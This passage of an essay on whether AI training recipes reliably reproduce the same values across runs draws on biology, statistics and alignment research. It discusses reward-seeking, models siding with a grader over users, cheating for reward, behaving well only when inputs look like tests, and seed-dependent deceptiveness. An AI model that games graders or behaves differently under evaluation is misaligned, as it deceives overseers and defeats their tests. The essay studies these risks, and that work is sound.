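The fly's dorsal cluster neurons fit this pattern, since chance decides which neurons connect to the medulla but the number usually stays near 12. Parental love, which nearly everyone has to some degree, also fits. *broad picture of human values*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, goes further by claiming that all people share a single deep goal, related to flourishing, that is stable across lifetimes and cultures. This claim is based on its author's impression of human psychology, not on measurement.

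In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Steven Byrnes proposes that the brain's learned preferences start out random, but genes supply a reward function, a built-in tendency for some thoughts and actions to feel good. As people move, change jobs and fall in love over a lifetime, they try out many ways of thinking and behaving and keep the ones that feel most rewarding. Byrnes uses this to explain why parents have little lasting effect on personality. It also implies that two people with the same reward function could start from different random wiring and end up with similar preferences. Byrnes allows for exceptions, such as childhood phobias and regional accents. A commenter adds that finding the most rewarding way to live might take longer than a lifetime.

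Personal history matters more in shard theory, which Pope developed with Alex Turner. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of someone who feels rewarded when a friend smiles. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to visit the friend, and over time these thoughts become a lasting influence on the person's choices. Someone with the same reward circuits but no such friend might never develop that influence. Pope gives a similar explanation for why people like ice cream. Their reward circuits respond to sugar, fat and salt, so those who eat ice cream tend to want more. On this theory, a value recurs when people share both the reward and the experiences that trigger it. Runs of one training recipe use the same pretraining text in a different order, but each run generates many of its own experiences in reinforcement learning.

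Animals develop reliably partly because natural selection has removed genotypes whose development often went badly wrong. The most serious objection to the argument for recurrence is that AI developers have had much less opportunity to select training recipes for repeatable values, because they seldom train the same large model twice. They do choose recipes for good test scores, so skills might well recur more reliably than values.

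Defenders of the argument can reply that training corrects deviations directly, without any evolutionary history. For example, the image network with one altered weight differed widely from the original early on but ended up almost exactly as accurate. But training can correct only what its examples and rewards cover. The three runs that taught a model to reason in Greek all succeeded, but they differed greatly in how often the model left out the requested final line. Honesty should recur across runs if a training recipe covers it as thoroughly as that one covered Greek, but it may not if the recipe covers it as little as that one covered the final line.

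### What reinforcement learning favors

The rewards in reinforcement learning may also affect traits that nobody intended to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average of a trait. In its simplest form,

$\Delta \bar{z} = \dfrac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$

where $z$ is the trait and $w$ is fitness, or in this case reward. Suppose half of a model's answers are polite, and that polite answers earn 0.6 on average while the others earn 0.4. If answers became more common in proportion to their reward, the polite share would rise from 50% to 60%, even if the scoring program ignored politeness. In the paper's simulations, traits that correlated with reward spread in this way, although they had no effect on the reward. A trait that was absent from all the answers could not spread.

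Chance therefore has a large effect when a rewarded strategy is rare. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning up a trick for cheating. A training run with 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of never trying the trick, while a run with 10,000 attempts has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance. If the trick spreads once a model finds it, longer training makes the runs more alike because nearly all of them learn to cheat.

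Varied training may have a similar effect. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favors strategies that work across many environments (kinds of task, each with its own way of scoring answers). One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader will reward and does that.

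*Physics of RL*, an earlier and simpler model, helps explain why. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts, seeking reward by reasoning about the grader in 1,000 of them and using task-specific skills in the other 9,000. With one environment, the task-specific skill is practiced in all 9,000. With 100 environments, each task-specific skill is practiced in only 90, while reward-seeking still gets the benefit of 1,000 attempts if practice in one environment helps equally in all the others.

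In *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking wins in varied training if it gives some advantage on average and transfers between environments at least as well as the specific skills do. The model also assumes that improving at a task by one route doesn't help with the other, which its author considers probably unrealistic.

Experiments on real models have had mixed results. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one run and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. The later versions sided more with the grader. Apollo Research, which took part in that work, also reports that training another model to cheat for reward raised its average shift toward the grader from 33% to 86%. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. So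 reinforcement learning doesn't push every model equally strongly toward reward-seeking. The o3 and Olmo 3 tests compared stages of training, not repeated runs, so they don't show whether another run of either recipe would have turned out the same.

The two arguments may be right about different values. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats a model's final motivations as the result of both selection and the tendencies the model had before selection, and compares this to updating a prior belief on new evidence. Suppose the odds that a model uses a certain strategy are 1 to 10 at the start of run A and, by chance, 1 to 1,000 at the start of run B. Both runs then go through 20 rounds of training.

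| Run | Use of the strategy at the start | After 20 rounds, if each round doubles the odds | After 20 rounds, if the alternative earns the same reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | over 99.9% | 9% |
| B | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Selection erases the difference between the runs only when the rewards clearly favor one strategy. Values that affect the reward should therefore recur across runs more reliably than values that don't. In real training, random sampling can also make runs drift apart when two strategies earn the same reward.

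### Path dependence

AI safety researchers debated this question before they had much evidence. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) define path dependence as how sensitive a model's behavior is to the details of its training. At one extreme, the circuits a model learns early survive and determine how it behaves in new situations. At the other, later training replaces those circuits, and every run arrives at much the same result. Hebbar and Hubinger were mostly agnostic about which extreme is closer to the truth. Their questions for experiments included whether properties such as deceptiveness vary between random seeds.

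Hebbar and Hubinger also saw advantages in path dependence. If early circuits survive, a developer can test a model halfway through training, while it is still fairly simple, and expect the results to hold for the finished model. If later training replaces those circuits, the early test is of little use, but separate runs should be more alike. They point out that this trade-off is only an assumption, because consistency over time and consistency between runs might not be opposites. Animals give some reason for the same caution. In flies, turning bias and path width both persist over time and differ widely between individuals, but a trait can also be stable in each animal and nearly the same in all of them.

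In the comments, one reader offered to bet that most current architectures have essentially no path dependence, since other people can usually reproduce published results. Another replied with a tiny network trained to separate two groups of points. Penalizing large weights for only the first 100 steps changed its boundary, and the new boundary persisted for at least 5,000 further steps. The first reader didn't dispute the result but wouldn't call it path dependence, because the ordinary randomness of training would almost never produce it.

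In biological terms, the first reader was thinking of developmental stability and the second of plasticity. A training recipe could be high in both, with a thousand seeds giving the same values but one small change in the settings giving different ones. A company could then rely on another company's results only if it copied the recipe exactly. Another reader expected path dependence to matter most in reinforcement learning, where a model's behavior affects what it learns from next.

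### How much variation is too much

Training runs always differ in some way, but the practical concern is whether any run differs enough to be dangerous. Suppose a developer can measure a value such as honesty and sets a limit on how far a run may deviate from the intended level. If the deviations follow a bell curve centered on that level, the share of unacceptable runs depends only on how large the limit is relative to the standard deviation.

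| Limit, in standard deviations | Runs outside the limit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32% |
| 2 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 0.006% |

How much spread is acceptable depends on the trait. A developer may not care if one model jokes twice as often as another trained with the same recipe, but will care a great deal if it is twice as willing to help build a weapon. If a trait is normally distributed and the acceptable limit is two standard deviations from the average, halving the spread puts the limit four standard deviations away and cuts the number of bad runs about 700-fold. Some fly lines vary more than others around the same average. If training recipes also differ in this way, a developer who compares only average scores won't notice.

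These percentages depend heavily on the assumption of a bell curve, but Hebbar and Hubinger raise the possibility that runs fall into distinct clusters instead. If 95% of runs scored 0 for deceptiveness and 5% scored 10, the average would be 0.5 and the standard deviation 2.2, so a score of 10 would be more than four standard deviations above average. A bell curve with the same average and spread would put fewer than 1 in 100,000 runs that high, rather than the actual 1 in 20. The two failed PolyPythias runs show that occasional outliers are a realistic concern.

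### Consistent mistakes

Even if all the runs agree, they may all be wrong. Statisticians divide the average squared distance from a target into two parts:

$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$

Bias is how far the average run is from the target, and variance measures how far the runs scatter around their own average. Suppose a developer tries two recipes and could somehow measure the errors in the resulting values:

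| Recipe | Bias | Standard deviation between runs | Mean squared error | Error after averaging ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 10 | 1.9 |
| B | 4 | 0.5 | 16.25 | 16.0 |

Recipe B's runs are further from the target on average, and combining them barely helps because they share nearly the same error. Someone who only compared the runs with one another would miss this and prefer B, because its runs agree much more closely. The last column assumes that averaging several models also averages their errors, which is true of simple numerical predictions but might not be true of values.

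Højmark and colleagues recall a well-known case in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Both habits earned the same reward in training, so the reward could not favor the intended one. If running right is easier to learn than recognizing a coin, most agents will learn to run right whatever their random seed, and they will agree because of a flaw in the training levels. A developer could discover the mistake by moving the coin, but not by training more agents on the same levels.

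If varied training does favor reward-seeking, it could make runs more consistent but worse. Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement, because when a question has only one acceptable answer and two runs answer differently, at least one of them is wrong.

### One run copied a million times

Individuals of a species develop separately, whereas an AI developer usually trains one model and runs many copies of it. Even marbled crayfish, which are genetically identical apart from mutations, each grow their own nervous system. Copies of a model have identical weights, so they share every fault that training left in them. Their answers can still differ, mainly because they received different prompts or drew different tokens at random.

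Suppose development goes seriously wrong in 5% of cases. Among a million animals that developed independently, about 50,000 would be affected, and the number would rarely differ from that by more than a few hundred. Among a million copies of one model, the expected number is also 50,000, but there is a 95% chance that none are affected and a 5% chance that all of them are.

Copies are also poor at checking each other. If two independent reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous plans, about 1% will get past both. If the reviewers are copies with the same blind spot, the full 10% may get past both.

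A developer could hedge by deploying models from several training runs, much as some genotypes may benefit from producing varied offspring. If each of ten independent runs has a 5% chance of producing a faulty model, it is almost impossible for all ten models to be faulty, but there is a 40% chance that at least one is. Hedging makes sense if a fault in a tenth of the deployed copies does about a tenth of the damage that a fault in all of them would do. If a single faulty model could cause a catastrophe, deploying models from ten runs increases the danger. Hedging also doesn't reduce bias, because models trained with the same biased recipe tend to share the same fault.

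### What testing several runs can reveal

Repeated runs can still tell a developer something about a recipe. If a fault occurs independently in a share $p$ of runs, the probability of seeing it at least once in $n$ runs is

$1 - (1 - p)^n$

| Share of runs with the fault | Chance that three runs are all clean | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 5 |
| 20% | 51% | 14 |
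| 5% | 86% | 59 |
| 1% | 97% | 299 |

Experiments on larger models usually use three seeds. Three will probably reveal a fault that affects half of all runs, but will usually miss one that affects 5%. If none of the three runs shows the fault, the developer can rule out only fault rates above 63%, with 95% confidence.

The table also assumes that the test detects the fault whenever it is present. If the test detects it only half the time, a 5% fault rate looks like 2.5%, and the developer needs 119 runs instead of 59. Reward-seeking is especially hard to test for, because a model that acts to get its grader's approval may behave well whenever its input looks like a graded test.

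Nobody is likely to train 59 copies of a leading model from scratch. Pretraining once and repeating only the post-training would cost less, but it would measure only part of the variation. If pretraining sometimes produces a fault that post-training can't remove, either all 59 runs will have it or none will, so they count as one run for that fault. Repeating the recipe with small models would cost even less, but small models may vary more than large ones or have different faults.

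Testing the model that people will use usually makes more sense than testing models from other training runs. If a developer knows that 5% of runs produce a serious fault, the deployed model has a 5% chance of being faulty, however many other runs turn out clean. A test of the deployed model that detects the fault 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm would lower that chance to about 0.5% if the model passed. Other runs are more useful when the fault rate is unknown. If every rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely at first, 59 clean runs would put the chance of a fault in the next run at 1 in 61, or about 1.6%. That is still about three times the chance left after testing the deployed model, and it requires 59 training runs.

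Auditors should test the finished version, since later training can change the behavior they saw at an earlier stage. Qwen3-235B, for example, seemed harmless for the first part of its training on insecure code and then became misaligned. A model retrained with a new seed also needs its own audit, even if nothing else about the training has changed.
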